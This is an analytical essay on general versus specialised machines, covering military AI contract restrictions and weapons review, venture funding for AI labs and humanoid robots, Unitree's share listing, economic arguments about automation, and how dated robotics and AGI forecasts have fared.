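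Both descriptions can be accurate. A contract clause doesn't change what a model can do, but a habit of refusing certain requests stays in the model until somebody trains it out. The maker's intentions can therefore still affect how a model behaves after it is sold, though they don't determine how it is used. A robot arm, by contrast, keeps no trace of its old job once a worker changes its hand. Testing how often Claude Gov refuses lawful requests would give better evidence about the military risk than a refusal by the commercial version.

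OpenAI says its contracts with the department, like Anthropic's two restrictions, rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet ChatGPT is on GenAI.mil and Claude is not. The reason may be the exact wording of the restrictions, who decides unclear cases, or the public quarrel.

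On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such requests usually fail but this one has a better chance. Contractors may have to report Anthropic's products used in their work for the department or remove them, so a company that built a military tool on Claude may need to rebuild it on another model.

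### Reviewing a weapon that can change its task

Weapons law, like the civilian rules on intended purpose, depends on a description of use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers examine the weapon's normal and expected use. They consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

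The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, adds rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing, senior approval for many systems before development and again before use, and new tests after changes, including those that come from machine learning. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

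These rules suit a missile that does one thing in the same way for twenty years. A program that could run on five vehicles, with four kinds of equipment, and do six tasks would have 120 combinations to test. To be reasonably sure that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, so testing every combination separately would take 360,000 attempts. A major update could make much of that evidence out of date.

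Testers can reduce the work by checking the shared program once and each vehicle separately, but only if combining them creates no new problems. They can also approve a few combinations and forbid the rest, much as the FDA cleared Aidoc's software only for rib fractures.

A language model is harder still to describe. Deployed versions of Claude don't change on their own, which helps testers, but a user can give the same model a new task by typing a sentence. The model also may not count as a weapon. If it summarises reports for an officer, it doesn't fire anything, but an error in the summary could lead her to approve an attack on the wrong building. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36, which also covers new "means or method of warfare", extends to such tools.

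A contract for "all lawful uses" does little to help a reviewer, who has to know what a system will be used for before deciding whether that use is lawful.

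## Who pays for general machines and why

Armed forces buy both narrow and general machines with public money. Investors provide most of the money for general AI models and humanoid robots, years before they know whether the product will work or sell. Their spending is therefore better evidence of what they expect than of what the machines can do.

### Where the money goes

The table shows venture capital, the money that investors give young companies in exchange for shares. The first row comes from the data company CB Insights, reported in Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The next three come from F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026). F-Prime is a venture capital firm that owns shares in robotics companies, and its totals cover only the Americas, Europe and Israel. The last row is an estimate by iiMedia Research, reported in City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too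 Expensive for Investors*.

| Who received it | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $227 billion | January to September 2026 |
| Makers of robots for one industry | $11.9 billion, including $6.3 billion for defence | 2025 |
| Makers of humanoids and general robot models | $6.1 billion | 2025 |
| Self-driving vehicle companies | $0.9 billion | 2025 |
| Chinese companies in "embodied AI" | $16.4 billion | January to June 2026 |

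OpenAI and Anthropic took about a third of the world's venture capital in those nine months. They raised 37 times the investment that F-Prime counted in humanoids and general robot models for all of 2025. If robot makers keep using adapted language models, as Waymo and Google DeepMind already do, they will benefit from this money without having raised it.

Robot companies serving one industry still raised nearly twice as much as the generalists in 2025. But the generalists' total was only $0.1 billion in 2021, and it tripled between 2024 and 2025. F-Prime also found that all the growth in robotics funding over the previous two years came from rounds of $50 million or more. Smaller start-ups raised about as much as before.

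The two groups are hard to separate. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), from the research firm PitchBook, counts $27.7 billion in venture capital worldwide in 2025 and sorts companies by the market they serve. It puts Galbot under industrial robots, Robotera under consumer robots and Physical Intelligence, which raised $600 million, under software. The 70% growth it reports for industrial robotics therefore includes some money for humanoids.

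Totals for 2026 are higher, but they differ widely. According to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*, the data firm Crunchbase counted $9.9 billion for robotics in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the year's total would be about $40 billion. Prosus Ventures (2026), an investor, expects $89 billion for the year, so it probably counts many companies that Crunchbase leaves out.

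### The weight of defence

Investment in defence robots in the regions F-Prime covers rose from just under $1 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2025. Excluding defence, companies making robots for a single industry raised $5.6 billion in 2025, less than companies making general-purpose robots. The specialists' lead in funding therefore depends on military demand, and a lasting peace could end that lead even if the technology stayed the same.

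Funding for defence and security robots worldwide totalled $8 billion in 2025, of which $6.2 billion went to uncrewed aircraft, according to PitchBook. Defence technology more broadly received $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026).

Investors also pay more for a share of a defence company. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Defense robotics valuations are pulling ahead* compares valuations at Series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round. The median in 2025 was $105 million for defence robotics companies and $50 million for other robotics companies. In figures for part of 2026, the medians rose to $173 million and $112 million, and the ratio fell from about 2.1 to about 1.5. Bessemer invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in high valuations, but the pattern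 makes sense because an army at war has an urgent need and a large budget, and can order thousands of identical machines.

### Unitree's flotation

Unitree, the Chinese humanoid maker, sold a tenth of its shares to the public in August 2026, raising 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) at 150.8 yuan a share. On 19 August, the first day of trading in Shanghai, the shares opened at 1,100 yuan and closed 460% above the offer price. The closing price valued the company at 341.7 billion yuan (about $51 billion), according to City News Service's *Unitree Starts Shanghai Trading With a Bang. Can Investor Euphoria Last?* *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (Gordon, 2026) gives a valuation of $66 billion, which matches the opening price.

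A price-to-earnings ratio divides the value of a company by its yearly profit. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026) takes a ratio of 219 at the offer price from the prospectus. By the close, the shares cost 5.6 times as much, which gives

219 × 5.6 ≈ 1,230

That agrees with the figure of more than 1,200 in *China's real robot revolution is not about humanoids*, a Financial Times commentary by Wu. But the prospectus ratio implies a profit of about 278 million yuan. *Unitree's shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a 2025 profit of 591 million yuan, which gives a ratio of about 578 at the close. One-time items may explain the difference between the two profit figures.

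Both ratios are extremely high. Ma (2026), in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*, gives an industry average of 38.6. For Unitree's ratio of 578 to fall to that average at the same share price, the company would have to earn 15 times as much. In the first half of 2026, its revenue grew by 49%, but its profit excluding one-time items fell by 19%. Even if profit grew as fast as revenue did, a fifteenfold increase would take nearly seven years.

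The first-day jump is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for humanoids than it looks. Gordon explains that Chinese regulators try to keep offer prices low, so popular shares often rise sharply when trading begins. Three weeks earlier, a memory-chip maker had also gained 460% on its first day.

The share price has swung widely since then. It fell to about 405 yuan in mid-October and was back at 657 on 6 November. During that recovery, the bank JPMorgan raised its price target from 300 yuan to 995, according to CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks*. The upgrade came after Unitree's founder suggested that a breakthrough in physical AI could come within a year. Unitree warned shareholders that the humanoid industry was still at an early commercial stage.

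### The Chinese state as backer and critic

Unitree's state shareholders include the national social security fund and investors linked to state companies in oil, electricity and telecommunications. State-owned enterprises also buy humanoids, so public money supports the industry through both investment and purchases. According to Reuters' *Unitree soars in Shanghai debut, a milestone for China’s humanoid robotics sector*, the government hopes that robots will make up for a shrinking workforce, and the perceived state support attracts private investors. Yan Kai, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told Reuters that political and economic considerations, rather than valuation models, set the share price.

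The same government had already warned of a bubble, though it objected to duplication rather than to general-purpose robots. On 27 November 2025 Li Chao, spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planner, said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids. Capital Brief's *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector* quotes her on the difficulty of balancing the "speed of growth against the risk of bubbles". According to Fortune (2025), she feared that a flood of nearly identical robots would crowd out real research, but Beijing would still speed up work on core technologies and support places to train and test robots.

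Funding continued after the warning. Gordon reports that analysts at HSBC wrote in July 2026 that the surge in robot shipments could be an illusion. They didn't expect it to last another year or two unless the robots' AI improved significantly.

### Why companies want a copy of a worker

Some economists think that investors and engineers have reasons to prefer human-like machines even without a bubble. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues that three groups lean too far towards imitating people:

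- Engineers like a clear target. Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and human performance has served as a benchmark ever since. Physical Intelligence, for example, compared its shirt-folding robot with its own operators.
- Managers know what each job costs, and wages are often their largest expense. Putting a machine in a worker's place is also easier than redesigning the business around something new.
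- Lawmakers tax wages more heavily than investment in machines.

The trap is political as well as economic, because workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power and, with it, the influence to change the rules. If the machine helps them do something new, employers still need them. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation limits what a society can gain. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had more leisure and more pottery, but still no vaccines.

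Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made a related argument in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019). They blame the tax system and the business models of a few large technology companies, which pay for much of the research on AI and employ few people for their size. In 2020, they and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but software and equipment at only about 5%.

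A simple example shows how this can make an inferior machine pay:

1. A worker will accept a job for $75 a day after tax. If tax takes a quarter of the employer's cost, the employer pays $100.
2. A machine that does the same work costs $90 a day before tax. If tax takes 5% of the total, the employer pays about $95.
3. The employer saves $5 a day by choosing the machine, although without taxes it would cost $15 more than the worker.

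The tax treatment gives companies a reason to automate, but not to choose a general machine, because a welding robot gets the same treatment as a humanoid. The argument about business models comes closer to explaining general machines, because a company that can sell one model to millions of customers has more to gain from breadth than a company that makes welding robots.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied to these worries in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that automating one task can let more people do the rest of the job. London's taxi drivers used to spend years memorising streets. Navigation software copied that skill, which hurt the drivers who had learned it but let many more people work as drivers. Similarly, a model that diagnoses as well as a doctor might let nurses treat more patients. The economists would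 therefore judge a technology by its effects on workers, not by whether its makers set out to imitate people.

Their reply holds only if the machine leaves part of the job to people. A driverless taxi takes over the driving as well as the navigation, and a humanoid that could do a whole job would leave nothing for the new workers to do. The reply is more convincing for the machines on sale now, which mostly do parts of jobs, than for the humanoids their makers promise.

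### The argument from competition

Companies might also buy general machines because they fear their rivals will. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) expects that generally intelligent machines will be fairly cheap to put to work once they are feasible, and that every large company, government and organisation will then have to build and use them or risk extinction.

Suppose two parcel companies each earn $10 million a year. A general machine costs $2 million a year, and if only one company has it, that company takes $5 million of the other's profit.

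| | Rival does not buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not buy | $10 million | $5 million |
| Company buys | $13 million | $8 million |

Each company makes $3 million more if it buys, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore buy, and each ends up with $8 million instead of the $10 million it would have made if neither had bought. Customers gain nothing in this example either, though in practice competition might lower prices.

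The numbers are based on the assumption that the machine works and gives its owner an advantage. A faster specialised parcel sorter would put the same pressure on both companies, so competition pushes them towards the best machine for the work, whether or not it is general. Bach expected many kinds of task-specific AI to arrive first. He also thought that general machines would at first have the motives of the organisations using them, which is a reason to doubt that a shared model would make those organisations behave alike.

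States may act on the argument before the machines are ready, because a government that waits for proof could fall years behind. China's support for humanoids and the American ban on new foreign-made robots both fit this pattern.

### Performance, wages or expectation

Some of the most valuable robot companies are those whose machines already do the most useful work, but investors do not seem to pay mainly for proven performance. F-Prime reports that Waymo raised $16 billion early in 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and calls it the only self-driving company in the West with meaningful deployments. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, was worth about $201 billion at the end of 2025, or about 21 times its yearly revenue. By comparison, Unitree was worth about 200 times its 2025 revenue at its first close.

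Figure is a clear counterexample. Investors valued the company at $39 billion in September 2025, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier. According to *Robots* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, Figure was worth more than FANUC, although Figure had shipped about 150 robots and FANUC had installed over a million. Chinese share prices show a similar pattern. Geekplus, which supplies warehouse robots, increased its revenue by 25% and its new orders by 36% in the first half of 2026. On 6 November its shares were 62% below their offer price, while Unitree's were 335% above theirs. Geekplus was losing money and Unitree was not, which explains some of the difference, but the two had similar revenue.

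The size of the wage bill better explains the interest in humanoids. *AI Is Getting a Body* (2026), by Beer, an investor, describes how Agility rents out its robot, Digit. Documents for investors put the rent at roughly $8,500 a month and compare it with about $30 an hour for a human worker. To match the worker's cost, the robot has to do as much each month as a person does in 283 hours. At a person's speed, that is well over one and a half full-time jobs. If the robot worked only one eight-hour shift each weekday, it would cost about $49 an hour, more than the worker.

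Agility says Digit costs it $10 to $12 an hour to run, and expects this to fall to $2 or $3. These figures come from a company that sells the robot and is preparing to list its shares. In *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger also projects about $2 an hour, but for advanced robots that cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, including all training. It says robotic hands now last less than a year in heavy use, which makes such low costs hard to reach soon.

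Wages don't explain the whole pattern. Farms, warehouses and building sites employ large numbers of people, yet robots for them attract little investment. Investment in warehouse and logistics robots fell by 28.5% in 2025, according to PitchBook. Defence attracts more investment than any of these sectors, although investors don't value attack drones for saving wages.

Expectation of future value best fits the evidence on why investors fund humanoids. State of AI had predicted that this funding would cool, but later concluded that investors were paying for the chance that robots with general models would become a platform for many uses. Suppose an investor thinks a humanoid company has a 5% chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $50 billion, so $39 billion looks like a fair price. If the true chance is 1%, the company is worth only $10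 billion. The investor can't tell which chance is right from a few hundred shipped robots.

Expectations about general-purpose machines can also raise the share price of a company that makes specialised ones. Dobot, a Chinese maker of robot arms, announced a humanoid in March 2025, and its shares rose to about 4.5 times their offer price. Mainland investors had gained access to the shares at about the same time, so the humanoid wasn't the only cause. By November 2026 the shares had fallen below their offer price.

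### Machines that few investors want

The same arithmetic makes a modest specialist less attractive to investors. A company that makes strawberry-picking robots might have a 60% chance of being worth $500 million, which gives it an expected value of $300 million. It is much more likely to succeed than the humanoid company, but an investor hoping for a hundredfold return would have to value it at $5 million or less today.

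F-Prime's figures fit this account. In 2025, companies making robots for farming, laboratories, homes, and construction and mining raised less than $500 million in each category. Four of the twelve closures and bankruptcies F-Prime lists for that year involved makers of farm machines or farm drones.

Low funding doesn't prove that these machines deserve more. A harvester may have only six weeks of work a year in which to earn back its cost, so investors may have been right to stay away. The better candidates for more funding are machines whose benefits would exceed their costs but whose market is too small for a venture investor, perhaps including a robot that handles samples of one rare disease. On Brynjolfsson's account, machines that let people do something new are also at a disadvantage, because a buyer can't compare them with a wage. But surgical robots let people do something new, and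 they attracted $1.1 billion in 2025. Intuitive had already shown investors how large the market could become, which nobody has done for most laboratory robots.

A buyer with one large task can justify a dedicated system by the savings on that task, without having to convince investors. Suppose a port handles 5 million containers a year and a dedicated system would save $4 on each. The port would save $20 million a year, so it could recover a $100 million investment in five years, even if the machines never did anything else.

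Wu describes two such buyers. The carmaker BYD runs thousands of automated arms on its lines in Xi'an, and some key parts of the work are close to fully autonomous. At Shanghai's Yangshan Port, driverless vehicles and remotely controlled cranes do nearly all the work in the world's largest automated terminal. These buyers pay for equipment from their own budgets, so their orders don't appear in counts of venture capital. China's robotics industry had more than $44 billion in revenue in 2025, about 175 times Unitree's $252 million.

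## Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

The return on an investment in humanoid robots depends partly on when they become useful, because a robot that first becomes useful in 2060 is unlikely to repay money invested today. Roboticists have published dated forecasts for decades, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### Moravec's lizard

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a schedule in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. Writing in 2008, he expected "universal robots" to pass through four stages, each with roughly the abilities of some animal. He gave the computing power for each stage in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

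1. Lizard, 20,000 MIPS. By 2010, robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but only in situations that their programs covered.
2. Mouse, 100,000 MIPS. Robots would adapt. Their software would count a fast job as good and a broken vase as bad, and favour whatever had worked.
3. Monkey, 5 million MIPS. Robots would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it.
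4. Human, 100 million MIPS, by 2040.

In an earlier book he had put the second and third stages at about 2020 and 2030.

The figure for humans starts from the retina, which checks about a million small regions of an image for edges or movement, ten times a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that one such check takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so the retina's work takes

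1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits and would therefore need 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. A home computer of 2008 managed about 10,000. He thought the gap would close in 20 or 30 years.

Moravec's lizard-level robot did not arrive by 2010, as he had forecast. That year households could buy a Roomba, which vacuumed by wandering at random, and factories could buy a tug from Seegrid, Moravec's company, that followed a route after a person had shown it once. By 2020 the better robot vacuums mapped the home, returned to their chargers and emptied their own dust, all of which Moravec had listed as next steps. But nobody sold a machine that did all four of the chores he expected of the lizard-level robot, and in 2026 the nearest thing is a humanoid cleaner that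 a few people in San Francisco can hire by the hour.

A lack of computing power was not the cause. By 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do some 80 trillion simple calculations a second, close to Moravec's figure for a human brain and 18 years ahead of his date. The comparison is crude, because he scaled up from the retina by weight and a graphics card's calculations aren't quite equivalent to the instructions he counted. But even if his estimates were a hundred times too low, there has been enough computing power for his lizard-level and mouse-level robots for years.

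The software came later than Moravec forecast. He had expected abilities to follow once computers were fast enough, and said it would count against him if robots still lacked a skill after their computers matched the whole brain. Getting around a cluttered house may be such a skill at the lizard's level. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in the summer of 2026 that no laboratory had shown a robot that could navigate just about any American home, with its steps and narrow gaps. He doesn't count small four-legged robots, which can scramble over steps but are, in his view, unsafe around children.

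Some methods from the later stages arrived before the products of the first stage. Robots now learn from rewards, as Moravec expected of the mouse stage, and humanoids learn to walk in simulation, as he expected of the monkey stage. Missing methods therefore explain only part of the delay. Moravec also knew from selling robots that customers wanted about six months without a fault and rejected machines that got stuck in a corner after a month of flawless work.

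His economic forecast has fared worse than his technical one. He expected sales of robot vacuums to pay for cleaning robots with arms, and then for larger robots that did many jobs. People bought tens of millions of vacuums, and the makers mostly used the money to build better vacuums.

### Brooks's dates

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba, and now runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for customers and investors. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists those most relevant to general and specialised machines, with their status in late 2026.

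| Prediction | Date | State |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within some area | Not before 2032 | Waymo has offered something close since 2024 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | No city has come near it |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | None on sale |
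| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | No convincing demonstration, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

In his summer update, Brooks declared several of these forecasts correct before their deadlines, including the one about 50 cities. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year. Waymo has expanded faster than that, but it would still have to more than triple its 15 areas by the end of 2027 to reach 50, so he is probably right.

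The prediction for 2032 looks wrong. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early, but objects that people still help the cars. Remote staff give them instructions, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

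Waymo's remote helpers affect its costs, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. But in the summer he agreed to count services with remote helpers towards the 50 cities, and by that standard the prediction for 2032 has already failed.

His record on Tesla is worse. In January he wrote that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. By November the Cybercab was giving rides to the public in Dallas, though Tesla's taxis had driven only about a hundredth as many driverless miles as Waymo's.

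A "no earlier than" prediction is also easy to get right, because it fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who had written "not before 2100" beside every item would have a similar record so far. Brooks took a greater risk when he gave a range of dates, predicting that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, although he had not known what it would be.

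Company executives did much worse. Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions they made about self-driving cars up to 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026, and by his count none had come true.

### Will humanoids learn to use their hands?

Brooks's most detailed forecast concerns convergence in body. He quotes the head of Figure, who contrasts millions of different robots with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that this plan needs hands about as good as a person's, and that the companies will not get them by their present methods. The essay dates from September 2025, and the argument runs as follows:

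1. Learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to record and prepare each of them. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep what a human listener needs.
2. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. People can't record a touch, store it and play it back to someone else.
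3. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In one experiment a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long.
4. Figure and Tesla said they would train their humanoids on video of people working, which contains no touch at all.
5. They may also be teaching the wrong thing. A robot policy reacts to what the robot senses at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

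From this he predicts that the dexterity of working humanoids will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

Brooks's readers raised good objections. One pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that she could not do most factory work, which often requires reaching into spaces nobody can see into. Another suggested that other sensors could replace touch, and Brooks replied that he was arguing only against learning from ordinary cameras. A third noted that people had also expected language models to fail, because the models had never experienced the things that words refer to. But that reader conceded that the internet has no comparable stock of data on dexterity.

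Stronger evidence against Brooks's view came within three months. Brooks had cited a set of challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, who argued in IEEE Spectrum that folding laundry suits current methods and does not show that robots can do everything else. Holson therefore chose chores he thought those methods would fail at, such as spreading peanut butter and turning a key in a lock. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model on the challenges, and the model solved many of them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away.

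He had expected that robots would need a sense of force to handle peanut butter and a many-fingered hand to use keys. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying, "I was wrong on all those counts". The robots had used only cameras and two-fingered grippers. Six days earlier, Physical Intelligence had also reported that its models became able to transfer skills from videos of people to robots as they grew, which is relevant to the objection to video.

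These results weaken the third step of Brooks's argument, at least for tasks that a camera can capture. They also support Moravec's 2008 view that the mechanical body was already adequate but the artificial brain was not. If a simple gripper can turn a key once it has the right model, the limitation was in the software.

The results don't refute the prediction for 2036, because it concerns robots in service. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model for the tasks and chose which results to publish. A robot that can spread peanut butter in a laboratory may still be too slow or unreliable to sell, and cameras can't help a robot find keys at the bottom of a bag. The results also don't support giving robots a human shape, since the grippers looked nothing like hands.

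Brooks also argues that legs make full-size humanoids dangerous to people nearby. Walking humanoids keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their motors, and if one falls, its legs can hit someone hard. Doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight and, by his reckoning, the energy too. In a simple fall, the energy would rise sixteenfold, because the weight also starts twice as high. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A commenter who wrote as one of the makers of Digit, Agility's humanoid, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely work outside a separate area, which would mean late 2027.

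Brooks does expect plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but with wheels, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups. He thinks people will still call them humanoids as they become many different machines for different jobs. AgiBot already counts its wheeled robots as humanoids, which is early evidence for this prediction.

### One system that builds a model car

A question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, addresses convergence in model more directly than most. It asks when somebody will announce the first "general AI system". The system must do four things:

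- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio, and ask questions designed to expose the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

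Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copied from a question on another forecasting site, requires "a single unified software system". Under the original's rules, a set of subsystems, each specialised for one of the tests, would not count. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its exam answers, or to name the parts and report its progress while it builds the car. This rule excludes convergence by merely bundling specialised systems together, and a collection of separate services like the one Drexler forecast might not qualify.

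The boundary is less clear for a robot in which a language model plans the work and a second model moves the arms. The robot could report its progress, but somebody would have to decide whether to count it as one system or two.

The robot needs only suitable "actuators", which could be two arms bolted to a table. The question requires only one successful demonstration, so a robot could qualify without being reliable or having any buyers. The car is probably the hardest requirement, since GPT-6 Astra could rarely fit even a round puzzle piece into its slot.

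In early 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The median was September 2032 by March 2026 and October 2032 by late July. It had slipped by two and a half years in about seventeen months, even though general models improved quickly over that time. Forecasters may have decided that the robot test was harder than they had thought, but the group also grew from about 1,500 people to 1,900, and the median alone can't separate the two explanations. Manifold gives an expected date in 2036, which is an average that a few very late guesses can make later.

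### Forecasts that leave out the body

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition doesn't require a robot, since it covers jobs such as accounting and programming and presumably leaves out plumbers and nurses' aides.

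In spring 2026, the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the forecasters with strong records. For the experts, multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by their median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

This date is nearly 18 years later than Metaculus's, even though it does not depend on a robot test. Beating the best professionals in every desk job is much harder than passing four fixed tests, and different people made the forecasts. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even if the panel is right, AI that meets its definition could run on one model or several, and it would not need to be able to handle physical objects.

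### What the banks expect

Banks forecast how many humanoids people will buy, which is evidence about bodies and markets. Their best-known forecasts differ enormously:

- Goldman Sachs predicted in February 2024 that makers would ship 1.4 million humanoids in 2035, for about $38 billion. This implies an average price of roughly $27,000. Its previous forecast had been $6 billion. The bank raised it because AI had improved and manufacturing costs had fallen by 40% in a year, twice as fast as it had expected.
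- Bank of America predicted in 2025 that shipments would rise from 18,000 that year to 1 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035, with 3 billion humanoids in use by 2060. It assumed that the parts for one robot would fall from about $35,000 to between $13,000 and $17,000.
- Morgan Stanley predicted in May 2025 that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, in a market worth about $5 trillion a year including repairs and support. It expected slow adoption until the mid-2030s, and prices in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 to $50,000.

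The Goldman Sachs and Bank of America forecasts overlap only in 2035, when they differ by a factor of seven. Bank of America's forecast requires shipments to grow by 88% a year for a decade. Shipments have grown faster than that so far, and the bank's figure for 2025 was close to IDC's count. But early growth from a small base is weak evidence of growth in later years, particularly when many buyers want robots for shows and research.

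The banks also disagree about who will buy humanoids. Bank of America expects about two-thirds to be in homes by 2060, while Morgan Stanley expects about 90% to do industrial and commercial work in 2050, much of it simple and repetitive. In Morgan Stanley's forecast, a billion machines could share the same general shape and still do specialised jobs.

All three banks earn fees when companies sell shares and when clients trade them, so they benefit from interest in a new industry. Even so, their forecasts are more cautious than those of some robot makers. Brooks cites a chief executive who expected humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, while Bank of America expects 1 million humanoids to ship worldwide that year.

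| Who | Date | What they forecast | Meaning of convergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, in Scientific American | 2008 | A freely moving robot with human-level intelligence | Body | 2040 |
| Brooks | September 2025 | "Humanoids" take many specialised forms | Body (against) | Within 15 years |
| Brooks | 2025 | Working humanoids still far less dexterous than people | Body (against) | Beyond 2036 |
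| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | One unified system passes four tests | Model | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical jobs | None directly | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Goldman Sachs | February 2024 | Humanoids shipped in a year | Body and market | 1.4 million in 2035 |
| Bank of America | 2025 | Humanoids shipped in a year | Body and market | 10 million in 2035 |
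| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | Humanoids in use | Body and market | Over 1 billion in 2050 |

Humanoid sales alone can't show whether humanoids are replacing specialised machines. If installations of industrial robots kept growing at their 2025 rate of 11%, they would rise from 600,000 to about 1.7 million a year by 2035. Annual humanoid sales would then be slightly lower than that under Goldman Sachs's forecast and about six times as high under Bank of America's. In either case, factories would be buying nearly three times as many industrial robots as they do now.
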